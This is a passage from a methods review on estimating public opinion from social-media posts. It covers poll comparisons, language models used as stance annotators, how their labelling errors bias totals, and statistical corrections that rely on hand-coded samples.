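The model labelled only the posts, so the second figure does not measure opposition. The hostile total includes every comment under a hostile post, even those that disagree with the post, make a joke or explain something. Two of the phrases that received the most votes in these comments, "closed loop" and "evaporative cooling", came from a single thread about why data centres use water, where one commenter called evaporative cooling the most environmentally friendly way to remove heat. The comments are also concentrated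 on big news stories, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause in construction. Koyama and colleagues describe the result as opposition dominating by volume rather than by disapproval, and they found that readers did not disproportionately vote down favourable posts.

Even the count of posts is questionable. The labelling rules put news of a rejected data centre in the "against" group, although a supporter could have posted it to complain about the rejection. Under the same rules, posts mentioning a benefit counted as favourable, including tips about technology shares and a story about a couple who heated their home with a data centre in the garden shed. When the researchers looked for common arguments in the 96 favourable posts, they kept only 12. They dropped the rest because the posts did not fit a theme or because the label looked wrong.

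The paper did not test its totals against a poll, but it quotes several survey results that allow a rough comparison. The Pew figures are from 2026. The Airedale survey is from 2025, and the company that published it sells cooling equipment for data centres.

| What is counted | Against or negative | In favour or positive | Negative share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 246 | 96 | 72% |
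| Comments under those posts | 43,946 | 5,154 | 90% |
| Pew: effect on the environment | 39% | 4% | 91% |
| Pew: effect on home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 86% |
| Pew: effect on quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 83% |
| Airedale: effect on the respondent's community | 19% | 45% | 30% |

The closeness of the comment count to Pew's figure for the environment is almost certainly luck, since nobody knows what the comments said. None of the survey questions is about whether people support or oppose data centres. Someone may think data centres harm the environment and still want one in town for the tax revenue. By choosing among the two Reddit counts and four survey questions, a researcher could report anything from near-perfect agreement to a gap of 60 points.

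Koyama and colleagues also report that the gap between hostile and favourable posts widened over 86 weeks. They measured the gap by subtracting one weekly count from the other, so it can grow just because people post more about the subject. For example, if weekly posts rise from 10 hostile and 4 favourable to 100 and 40, the gap grows from 6 to 60 even though the split stays the same. They would have needed the weekly shares to tell whether opinion on Reddit had changed.

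### Videos about AI

How researchers find posts can affect the total even more than how they count them. *Memes > Doom*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Free Systems, examined roughly 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos about AI from that year, with over 2 billion views in total. The team transcribed the speech with software, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, sorted the videos by attitude and topic. "Adopters" outnumbered "resisters" by about 3 to 1.

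But the team found the videos by searching for keywords related to positive or negative views of AI, so the ratio depends on which keywords they chose. A longer list of negative keywords could have produced a different ratio from the same platforms.

It is also doubtful that "adopters" express an opinion. Memes and visual effects, such as dancing animals, were the largest group of their videos, at 43% when weighted by views. Someone who uses AI to make such a video may still want the government to regulate AI, or worry about losing a job to it. If the 3-to-1 ratio is also weighted by views, which the article leaves unclear, removing this group would reduce it to about 1.7 to 1. Free Systems acknowledges that the ratio doesn't mean people feel positive about AI overall. The analysis is more useful as a description of what people may come across while scrolling. For instance, it found that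 data centres and energy made up only 6% of the resisters' content by views.

### Tests that a correlation should pass

Anyone comparing posts with a poll has to choose keywords, dates, a scoring formula, an averaging period and a lag between the two series. Researchers who use a language model must also choose the model and its instructions. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports only the best one can get a good correlation from nearly any set of posts.

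The simplest protection is to commit to all of these choices in writing before looking at the poll. Researchers can still do some tuning if they don't use the poll to guide it. Koyama and colleagues, for example, compared four language models and chose the one that agreed best with human coders. If they had been studying a poll series and had chosen the model whose totals came closest to the poll, the poll could no longer have served as an independent check.

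The fixed method then has to work on data that nobody used to develop it, preferably from a period when opinion moved differently. Success over a few years may not be enough. Conrad and colleagues describe an index that counted tweets with phrases like "fired" and "axed" to estimate new claims for unemployment insurance. It followed the official figures closely from 2011 until mid-2014, then diverged from them and did not come back into line.

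A method should also beat a simple alternative. Public opinion usually changes slowly, so the last poll is a good guess at the next one. In 2010, O'Connor and colleagues used past tweets to forecast Gallup's economic index 30 days ahead, and the forecasts correlated with the actual values at 0.775. Forecasts from the poll's own value 30 days earlier reached 0.804. Using both gave 0.810, so the billion tweets added almost nothing for someone who already had the poll. For elections, Gayo-Avello criticized researchers for comparing their methods with unrealistic baselines. For example, in a country where incumbents win nine races out of ten, a method that picks 90% of winners does no better than always naming the incumbent.

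Averaging and long-term trends make correlations look stronger than they are. Two years of data contain about 730 days but only 24 separate 30-day periods, and two unrelated series that both drift downwards will correlate strongly. One remedy is to count how often the two series move in the same direction from one period to the next. They would do so about half the time by chance. Conrad and colleagues found that the "jobs" tweets and the Michigan index in 2008–2009 moved together on 47% of days and in 52% of weeks. They moved together in 70% of months, but in only 61% when each month started on the second day instead of the first.

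In *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*, Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) measured how strong a correlation can be obtained from words unrelated to the subject. They took 1,000 tweets a day containing "Trump" from January 2017 to August 2019 and compared their sentiment with his approval rating in an average of polls. They tried every averaging period from 1 to 45 days and every lag of up to 30 days in either direction, for a total of 2,745 combinations. The best correlation, 0.516, came from the longest averaging period and the longest lag they tried, with the tweets 30 days behind the polls.

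They then repeated the search for 497 other words and symbols taken from a random sample of tweets. About 23 of these (4.6%) did better than "Trump", including "wanted", "enough" and "17". "Trump" still did better than most of the irrelevant words, so tweets containing it may carry a weak signal. But if the other 497 results had not been reported, a correlation of 0.516 would have looked like better evidence than it is.

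The same researchers had more success when they followed 4,189 politically active users through the 2016 election instead of searching for a word. After sorting these users into Democrats and Republicans, they found signs of a political reaction in how often the users tweeted and in the tone of their tweets. This is decent evidence that tweets contain political feeling, but the researchers compared the tweets with a single dramatic event, not a poll of the general public.

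## Tests of language models as readers of posts

Unlike a word list, a language model can classify a post's stance towards a target that the researcher names in the instructions. Researchers test how much this improves the labels by running several methods on the same posts and comparing the results with human coders' labels.

### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

A stance prompt contains the target, the post, the permitted labels and usually a definition of each label. The prompt in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) defines "favor" as support or approval and "against" as opposition, rejection or criticism. "Neutral" covers posts that show no stance, are unrelated to the target, only give information, or are too ambiguous to classify. If the post is a reply, the prompt also includes the earlier messages. For the hypothetical resident who wanted a congestion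 charge and called the council useless, changing the target from the charge to the council should change the label from "favor" to "against".

A few-shot prompt adds a handful of posts with their correct labels, such as a furious complaint about traffic labelled "favor". These examples show how the researcher separates one label from another, without changing the model. A chain-of-thought prompt has the model write some reasoning before it gives a label.

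Fine-tuning changes the model by training it on a few hundred or a few thousand hand-labelled posts. A program runs the model on each post, compares the predicted label with the human label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the human label more probable. After several passes, the researcher tests the model on labelled posts that were not used in training.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war, trained a small classifier on about 1,000 comments labelled by people and 38,000 labelled by a large language model. The researchers could then run the classifier cheaply on all of their data. A classifier trained this way can reproduce the large model's mistakes.

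### Tweets about Biden and Trump

*Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) compared six methods on tweets about the 2020 US presidential candidates. Two were word lists, VADER and the NRC emotion lexicon. Two were smaller trained models, SiEBERT and DeBERTa-NLI. SiEBERT classifies tone, and DeBERTa-NLI judges whether a text implies a given statement, such as that the author supports Biden. The other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted for a numerical stance score.

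The main test used 626 tweets, each from a different user. Of these, 250 named only Biden, 250 named only Trump, and 126 named both. Two people scored each tweet from −1 to 1 for each candidate it named, and their scores agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.85). The researchers also collected 20,442 tweets by members of Congress and assumed that members support their own party's candidate and oppose the other. In a sample they scored by hand, the assumed stances correlated with the actual ones at 0.87.

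The word lists barely distinguished between tweets from the two parties in Congress. VADER's scores correlated with party at 0.19 for tweets about Biden, and the NRC lexicon's at 0.29 for tweets about Trump. Without any tuning, GPT-4o's scores correlated with party at 0.80 for Biden and 0.89 for Trump. On tweets by ordinary users, GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.78. The highest correlation for any word list or untuned smaller model was 0.54, for SiEBERT on tweets that named only Biden.

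Tweets that name both Trump and Biden are harder to score. A tweet saying that Trump has wrecked everything and Biden can't arrive soon enough is angry in tone, but it opposes Trump and supports Biden. A method that measures tone gives both men the same score, so it is wrong about one of them. On these tweets, VADER's correlation with the human scores for Biden was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o did much better when the prompt named the target, but the GPT models also did poorly when the prompt asked for the sentiment of the tweet. Much of their advantage therefore comes from the fact that a prompt can name the target.

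Griswold and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate version of each model for each candidate, using 250 additional hand-scored tweets per candidate. GPT-4o tuned this way gave the best results. Tuning generally helped most with tweets that named both men, even though the training tweets named only one. The researchers also tried tuning on the Congress tweets, using party labels as a free substitute for hand scores. This helped the GPT models less than the hand scores did, but DeBERTa-NLI improved significantly only with the party labels, perhaps because there were thousands of Congress tweets to learn from.

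Tuning improved GPT-4o only slightly, and a prompt with four examples did nearly as well. The researchers did not analyze sarcastic tweets separately, and they removed emojis and images before scoring. Correlations don't reflect differences in level, so GPT-4o's average scores could still have been too high or too low.

### Newer models and human coders

Before large language models became common, researchers fine-tuned smaller models for each task. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) describes one of the best of these, BERTweet, which had a macro-F1 score of 80.5% on 21,574 tweets about Trump, Biden and Bernie Sanders. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of posts given the label that were labeled correctly, with recall, the share of posts that should have the label that received it. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across the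 labels.

In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT labelled stance, topic and framing better than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Törnberg found that GPT-4 was more accurate than both crowd workers and experts on political tweets. Haman (2026) reviews these studies in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* and shows how much models have improved since. On 1,000 posts about academic research, the best low-cost models chose the reference label 97% to 99% of the time, far more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT. Several could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars.

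The test was easy, though. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman assigned a reference label only when those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose it. This leaves out borderline posts, which are common in real data.

Li and colleagues used two existing collections of texts labeled by people. One has 3,006 English texts, each paired with a target. The other has 2,584 messages from Chinese conversations, many of which make sense only with the earlier messages as context.

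| Model | Accuracy, English texts | Accuracy, Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 61.0% |

On the English texts, a fine-tuned small model from 2024 did slightly better than GPT-5.6. On the conversations, the two strongest models were far ahead. GPT-5.6 had a macro-F1 of 73.6%, while the best score in the 2025 paper that introduced the collection was 43.8%. The scores may understate what the general-purpose models can do, since Li and colleagues ran them with reasoning switched off.

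GPT-5.6 confused support with opposition in only 35 of the 2,584 Chinese messages. Its other 620 errors all involved the neutral label, which is a catch-all for several kinds of post. People would probably also disagree about how to label some of these messages.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this idea on coding tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. They gave the same instructions to 13 language models and three human coders, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed more, their average alpha with each other was 0.61. Every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha with the humans between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the humans' average was 0.28,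 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The models disagreed with the humans mostly on texts that the humans also disagreed about. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third human's label about 89% of the time when the other two humans agreed, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Clearer instructions helped both groups. After the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more. *The Infrastructure Divide*, the study of Reddit posts about data centres, used a clarifying rule that posts giving only statistics carry no stance. Without it, two careful coders could easily disagree about a post that just lists a data centre's water use.

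This is good evidence that current models apply written instructions about as consistently as people do. However, the human benchmark was fairly low. The coders were the three researchers, who had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. Most of the tasks also concerned a text's topic or style rather than its stance. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports a smaller test of stance, in which four graduate students all agreed on only 37.5% of 40 statements. In 94% of comparisons, a language model was at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student was.

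### How good labels can give a bad total

Measuring public opinion requires the right total, and a high accuracy score doesn't guarantee one. Let *p* be the true share of posts that oppose a policy. Sensitivity is the share of opposing posts that the model labels as opposed. Specificity is the share of the remaining posts that it correctly labels as not opposed. Then

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

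Suppose that 60% of posts are opposed, and that a model detects opposition with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. Out of every 100 posts, the model correctly labels 42 as opposed (60 × 0.70) and wrongly labels another 4 as opposed (40 × 0.10). It therefore estimates opposition at 46%, a minority instead of a majority, even though 78% of its labels are correct, about the same as GPT-5.6's accuracy on the English texts.

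The observed share of opponents depends on how far missed opponents and false alarms offset each other. If all 22 errors per 100 posts were missed opponents, the observed share would be 38% instead of the true 60%. If all were false alarms, it would be 82%, and if there were 11 of each, it would be 60%. Collecting more posts does not correct an imbalance between the two, because averaging shrinks only the random part of the labelling error, as *SURGE* (2026), a study of sentiment over time, points out.

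Labelling errors also flatten trends. If true opposition in the example rises from 60% to 70%, the observed share goes from 46% to 52%, so a 10-point rise looks like a 6-point rise.

False alarms are the main problem when measuring rare opinions. If 2% of posts call for violence, a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 will put the share at 6.7%. Lowering the sensitivity to 0.50 reduces this estimate only to 5.9%, because most of the flagged posts are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that error rates from an ordinary test sample do not apply to totals weighted by views if widely seen posts are harder to label.

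Kotte (2026) found errors in *Two Wrongs, No Right* that were large enough to reverse a conclusion. Human coders labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets as against abortion, 16.4% as in favour, and the rest as neither. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9% as against. All three models put too many tweets in the "neither" category. Prompting Mistral to reason before answering raised its figure to 53.9%, while adding language about safety and fairness to the prompt lowered it to 37.1%.

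Zephyr labeled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, the same share as the human coders. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others, and these errors happened to cancel (0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.43). If only 10% of the tweets were hateful, the same error rates would not cancel, and Zephyr would label 28% as hate speech. Given the same prompt and tweets, Mistral labeled 75.2% as hate speech and Qwen2.5 labeled 70.6%.

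These models are small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and 280 tweets on one subject are a narrow test. The same version of Mistral was also the one that fell behind in the tests by Nakamura and colleagues. Kotte's figures can't be taken as typical of the best models in 2026.

A test that included larger models found smaller errors, though not all of them were small. In *Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) had three trained people label 1,698 texts about homelessness from Reddit, X, news sites and council meetings in US cities. They treated the majority label as correct and measured how far, in percentage points, each model's total was from the total based on those labels.

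| Label | Grok 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Phi-4 Mini | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not in my backyard" | +2.4 | +4.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 | +15.9 | +27.4 |
| States a fact or claim | −34.3 | −7.6 | −1.2 | −61.9 | −55.1 | −23.2 |
| Expresses an opinion | −20.2 | +10.7 | +7.0 | −16.4 | +16.4 | +25.2 |

Every model overstated local opposition to housing and services for homeless people. Grok 4 had the smallest error on that label but was 34 points off on factual claims, so a model can get one total nearly right and another badly wrong.

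Karr and colleagues examined 117 texts that at least three of the six models had wrongly labelled as "not in my backyard", to find the cause of the errors. Question marks appeared in 32.5% of these texts, compared with 9.7% of the texts that the models had correctly not given that label. Only 8.5% of the mislabelled texts contained words for opposing something. One was a complaint that everybody wants affordable housing but nobody will give up the garage and the backyard. Five of the six models labelled it as opposition, apparently because of its subject and vocabulary.

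There is less evidence on totals from the newest models. Li and colleagues counted how often GPT-5.6 confused each pair of labels, but not in which direction, so we can't tell from their results whether its totals were biased. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), which included GPT-5, found that models systematically overused some labels and underused others. Combining several models did not reliably remove the bias, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

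Fine-tuning doesn't reliably make the total accurate either. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model overcounted mentions of human values by 61% when the prompt included examples and undercounted them by 54% after fine-tuning. Researchers can correct a total if they know the model's error rates, but measuring those rates requires hand-coded posts from the same data.

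The formula also assumes that every post has one true label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some posts could reasonably be labeled more than one way. If 500 of 1,000 posts are clearly opposed, 350 are clearly not and 150 are ambiguous, the share opposed is between 50% and 65%.

### Party names, sarcasm, images and other languages

Some errors depend on who appears to be speaking. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos and made five versions of each. One named no party, and the others attributed the statement to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Two GPT and two Llama models then labelled every version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

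Naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely, on average, to label a statement positive, and naming the Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to label it negative. These averages include statements so clear that no party name would change the label. For a typical statement, which the models would usually label neutral without a party name, naming the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by 46 points, compared with 22 points for human coders in an earlier experiment. The names of the two centrist parties also had a significant effect on the models' labels, but not on the human coders'.

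A party name can help a model work out what a vague statement probably means, but using it can also distort measurements of opinion. If a post mentions that its author is a Republican, the model's label may partly reflect what Republicans usually think, which would hide dissenters and make the parties look further apart than they are. The models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, are now old. Researchers can check a newer model by swapping the party names in the posts they are studying and seeing whether the labels change.

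Sarcasm is still hard for small models. Haman found that Llama 3.2 3B matched the reference label on only 4% of the most difficult sarcastic posts. For text that mixes Hindi and English, *Small Wins Big* (2026) found that a small model fine-tuned for sarcasm beat much larger ones, which repeatedly misread sentences that named political figures or parties.

In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labelled 500 social-media comments, mostly in Bengali, and marked 35 as sarcastic. Claude marked 33, ChatGPT 12, Grok 7 and Gemini 2. In a larger shared sample, the models agreed no better than chance on which comments were sarcastic, so Claude's nearly correct count may well be another case of errors cancelling out.

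The models also differed widely on tone. The human annotators labelled 18% of the comments as negative, ChatGPT 5% and Claude 46%. Humans and models were all told to choose "neutral" when the tone was unclear. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok chose it far more often than the humans did, and Claude far less often. It's unclear how far these results carry over to other languages. The cheaper models in the tests by Li and colleagues did much worse in Chinese than in English, but the Chinese test used conversations, so the language may not have been the reason.

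Many political posts include an image, and some contain only an image. According to *MM-StanceDet* (2026), models that can process images still rely heavily on text when judging stance, including any text inside the image. The best method in *Rethinking Fusion* (2026) combined text and images and had an average macro-F1 of 69%. *ArPoMeme* (2026) tested three fairly small models on 549 Arabic political memes. One reached an F1 of 0.54 for detecting hostility. All three had high accuracy for detecting calls to action but an F1 close to zero, because such calls were rare and the models missed nearly all of them.

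## Correcting machine labels with hand-coded samples

To correct a total, researchers first hand-code some of the posts the model has labelled. Kotte recommends measuring the model's errors separately for each label instead of relying on average accuracy.

### Inverting the misclassification formula

In the earlier example, 60% of posts opposed a policy, but a model with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 put opposition at 46%. Solving the same formula for the true share gives

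true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is (0.46 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.36/0.60, or 60%. This model would flag 10% of posts if none were opposed and 70% if all were. The observed 46% is 36 points up a scale that is only 60 points long.

The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. For example, a researcher who took a sensitivity of 0.80 from a published test on other posts would get 51% instead of 60%.

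Error rates from the same posts are safer but still uncertain. Suppose that coders read 500 posts, chosen at random from 100,000, and find 300 opposed and 200 not. The model flagged 210 of the 300 and 20 of the 200. The formula again gives 60%, with a standard error of about 3.0 percentage points. But the coders' figure, 300 out of 500, is also 60%, and its standard error is only 2.2 points. In this case the researcher would do better to use the coders' figure alone. The formula uses the coded posts only to estimate the error rates, even though a random sample also gives a direct estimate of opinion. The formula makes more sense when the mix of opinions in the coded posts differs from that in the full set, for example because the coded posts come from a month when opposition was lower, and the error rates have stayed the same.

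### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that uses both kinds of information. For a total, the estimate is

average machine label over all posts + average of (human label − machine label) over the hand-coded posts

Survey statisticians already knew this as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

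In the example, the machine average is 46%. Among the 500 hand-coded posts, the model missed 90 opposed posts and wrongly labeled 20 others as opposed. The human coders therefore counted 70 more opposed posts than the model did, a difference of 14 percentage points. Adding 14 to 46 gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

The machine labels help because they show whether the 500 hand-coded posts are typical. Suppose that by chance 62% of them are opposed. The model will then tend to flag about 47.2% of them, compared with 46% of all posts, which suggests that the sample contains too much opposition. The method subtracts this 1.2-point difference from the estimate, lowering it to 60.8%.

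The standard error is the square root of

variance of (human label − machine label)/*n* + variance of machine label/*N*

where *n* is the number of hand-coded posts and *N* the number of machine-labelled ones. Here that is √(0.200/500 + 0.248/100,000), or about 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 from the hand-coded posts alone. It would take about 595 hand-coded posts to get the same precision without a model, so 100,000 machine labels are worth about as much as 100 more hand-coded posts. Labelling ten million posts would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from the first term.

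This gain is disappointing, and a worse model can make the estimate less precise. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70, the standard error would be 2.6 points, larger than if the model were ignored. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by giving the machine labels a weight estimated from the data. In the original example, 91% of flagged posts and 33% of unflagged posts are opposed. A flag therefore raises the chance of opposition by 58 points, so the best weight is about 0.58 rather than 1. With this weight, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the machine labels improve precision as much as about 265 extra hand-coded posts would. If the labels are useless, the weight goes to zero and the estimate uses only the hand-coded posts.

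The gain depends on the correlation between human and machine labels. When there are far more machine labels than human ones, the tuned method multiplies the effective number of hand-coded posts by about 1/(1 − correlation²). The correlation in the example is 0.59. A model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would have a correlation of 0.90, making 500 hand-coded posts about as informative as 2,500. The method therefore helps most when the model is already nearly accurate enough to use without correction, but the researcher needs the hand-coded posts to find that out.

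The method makes no assumption about how accurate the model is, but it needs the hand-coded posts to come from the same distribution as the rest. Posts that coders labelled last year, or picked because they looked interesting, do not qualify. The model must also be independent of the data. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on the 500 coded posts, or tries ten prompts and keeps the one that fits them best, will find fewer errors in those posts than the model makes on the others. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a version for researchers who must train the model on their own hand-coded sample. This version consistently gave more precise results than setting part of the sample aside for training.

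In *QuEst*, Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025) extend the correction to parts of a distribution, such as the average score of the most hostile tenth of posts. They show that, in large samples, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, reach a similar correction by giving every post a corrected label. For posts that nobody hand-coded, this is just a prediction of the human label. For hand-coded posts, it is

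prediction + (human label − prediction)/π

where π is the post's chance of selection for hand-coding. In the example π is 500/100,000, or 0.005, so each coded post stands for 200 posts. If the prediction is simply the machine label, the 46,000 flagged posts contribute 46,000, the 90 missed posts add 200 each, and the 20 false alarms subtract 200 each. The total is 60,000, or 60%.

The corrected labels make no sense for single posts (a hand-coded post that the machine missed gets a score of 200), but they are right on average, so researchers can use them in a regression as well as in a total.

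The prediction comes from a second, smaller model that learns from the hand-coded posts how the human label depends on the machine label and on anything else known about the post. To avoid predicting a post's label with a model trained on that same post, Egami and colleagues split the posts into five groups and predict each group with a model trained on the other four.

The main assumption is that the researcher knows π for every post and that it is never zero. π can differ between posts, which helps when an opinion is rare. In the earlier example where 2% of posts called for violence, 500 random posts would contain about 10 such calls. Coding 250 flagged and 250 unflagged posts would find about 68, and dividing by π would correct for the oversampling of flagged posts. Hand-coding only the flagged posts would not work, because the coders would never see the calls for violence that the model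 missed.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 17 existing collections of texts, using labels from Flan-UL2, a model that is now very old. They hand-coded 100 of the roughly 500 texts in each collection. The table gives four of the results. Typical error is the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and chance error.

| Task | Model accuracy | Bias of raw machine total | Coverage of its 95% interval | Typical error, hand labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
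|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.0 points | 0.6% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.0 points | 67.2% | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 0.0% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 9.8 points | 17.4% | 3.7 points | 3.6 points |

The corrected intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time on these tasks. Most of the improvement came from the hand-coding, and the machine labels then reduced the error by another 2% to 14%. On emotion, though, the raw machine total had a smaller typical error (2.9 points) than the corrected one. Someone who wants the closest estimate and doesn't need a trustworthy interval may sometimes do better without correction, but it is hard to know when.

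Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If coders overlook one in ten opposed posts and make no other mistakes, the corrected estimate will settle at 54% instead of 60%, and a narrow interval will make it look reliable. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, address this by adding expert review. Ordinary coders label the whole hand-coded sample, and an expert labels a random part of it. The expert can review mostly posts on which the coders disagreed, as long as posts on which they agreed also have a known chance of review. One correction then adjusts the coders' labels towards the expert's, and another adjusts the model's labels towards those corrected labels. In simulations and in a test on Wikipedia comments, the intervals had the right coverage. When the coders' labels were informative, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than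 with the expert's labels alone. The method still treats the expert's labels as correct, which is unavoidable when posts are ambiguous.

### LLM hacking and comparisons between groups

Researchers often want to compare groups or periods as well as measure a total. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, September 2025) tested how often machine labels lead to the wrong conclusion in such comparisons. The term "hacking" is borrowed from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

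"Large Language Model Hacking" (Baumann et al., 2025) took 37 labelling tasks from 21 existing datasets, including stance, ideology and hate speech, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. It ran the same test for each hypothesis with human labels and with machine labels, and counted the machine-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one.

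The best models had a risk of about 31%, and the smallest had a risk of about 50%. GPT-4o found a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, it missed the difference in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. The risk is half the sum of these three rates, so it gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. It does not estimate how many published studies are wrong.

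Deliberate cheating was even easier. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. This is partly because there were around 100 combinations to choose from, but the figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models. With the full set of models, a dishonest researcher could also hide 98.1% of real differences and reverse the direction of 68.3%.

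These figures probably overstate the problem for a careful researcher using a 2026 model, because the models tested are from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Conclusions also flip easily when a result is close to the significance threshold, where the error rate approached 70%. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which should have made the task easier. Even with an F1 score of 93%, some combinations of model and prompt got half of the hypotheses in a task wrong.

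Suppose, for example, that half of the posts come from younger users and half from older ones, and that 60% of each group's posts oppose the policy. Younger users are more often sarcastic, so the model's sensitivity is 0.60 for their posts and 0.80 for those of older users. Its specificity is 0.90 for both. The model then labels 40% of younger users' posts and 52% of older users' posts as opposed, a gap of 12 points where none exists. Inverting the formula with the overall sensitivity of 0.70 gives 50% and 70%, which widens the gap to 20 points even though the estimate for all posts is correct at 60%.

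*Benchmark Illusion* argues that choosing a model means choosing its errors, and that frontier models still disagree enough for estimates to depend on which one a researcher picks. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found a real case of errors that follow the structure of the data. When language models labelled online conversations, comments that addressed someone as "you" created a false pattern of escalation. The bias appeared on every forum studied, and correcting for validated error rates did not remove it. The study recommends using the model to help choose which comments people label, then reporting the result from the human labels.

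Prediction-powered inference can remove the false gap between age groups if coders label a random sample of posts from each group. But with 250 labeled posts per group, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so a real difference of 5 points would usually go undetected.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested 21 ways of using hand-coded texts. They chose texts at random, chose texts the model had labeled with low confidence, or used a program to predict where the model would be wrong. They then used the human labels alone, mixed them with uncorrected machine labels, or applied a statistical correction. For the last two methods, the machine labels came from a randomly chosen model, GPT-4o, or the model that did best on the coded texts.

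Mixing human and machine labels without correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives substantially, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, brought them down to the intended 5%. But these corrections raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used machine labels. How the researchers chose the texts for human labeling made little difference.

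This does not contradict the proof that tuned machine labels never hurt, because the proof is about precision in large samples, and a weight estimated from 100 texts can be far off. The datasets were also small, with at most about 10,000 texts, and the hand-coded sample could be as much as 70% of a dataset, so the machine labels had little to add. With 100,000 posts and a good model, a correction should still do better than human labels alone for a simple total, but probably not by enough to justify hand-coding far fewer texts.

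### AAPOR's criteria and disclosures

Rothschild and colleagues' May 2026 report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) gives four criteria for judging a use of AI. The report is for people who run surveys, but its criteria are easy to apply to posts too.

| Criterion | Question | For a study of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the model do the intended task? | Whether the labels capture stance on the policy and not tone |
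| Performance | How well does it do the task, by measures chosen in advance? | Error rates for each label against human coders |
| Sensitivity | Do small changes in prompt, data or model change the result? | The total under several prompts and models |
| Reliability | Does repeating the process give the same result? | Relabelling a fixed set of posts throughout a trend study |

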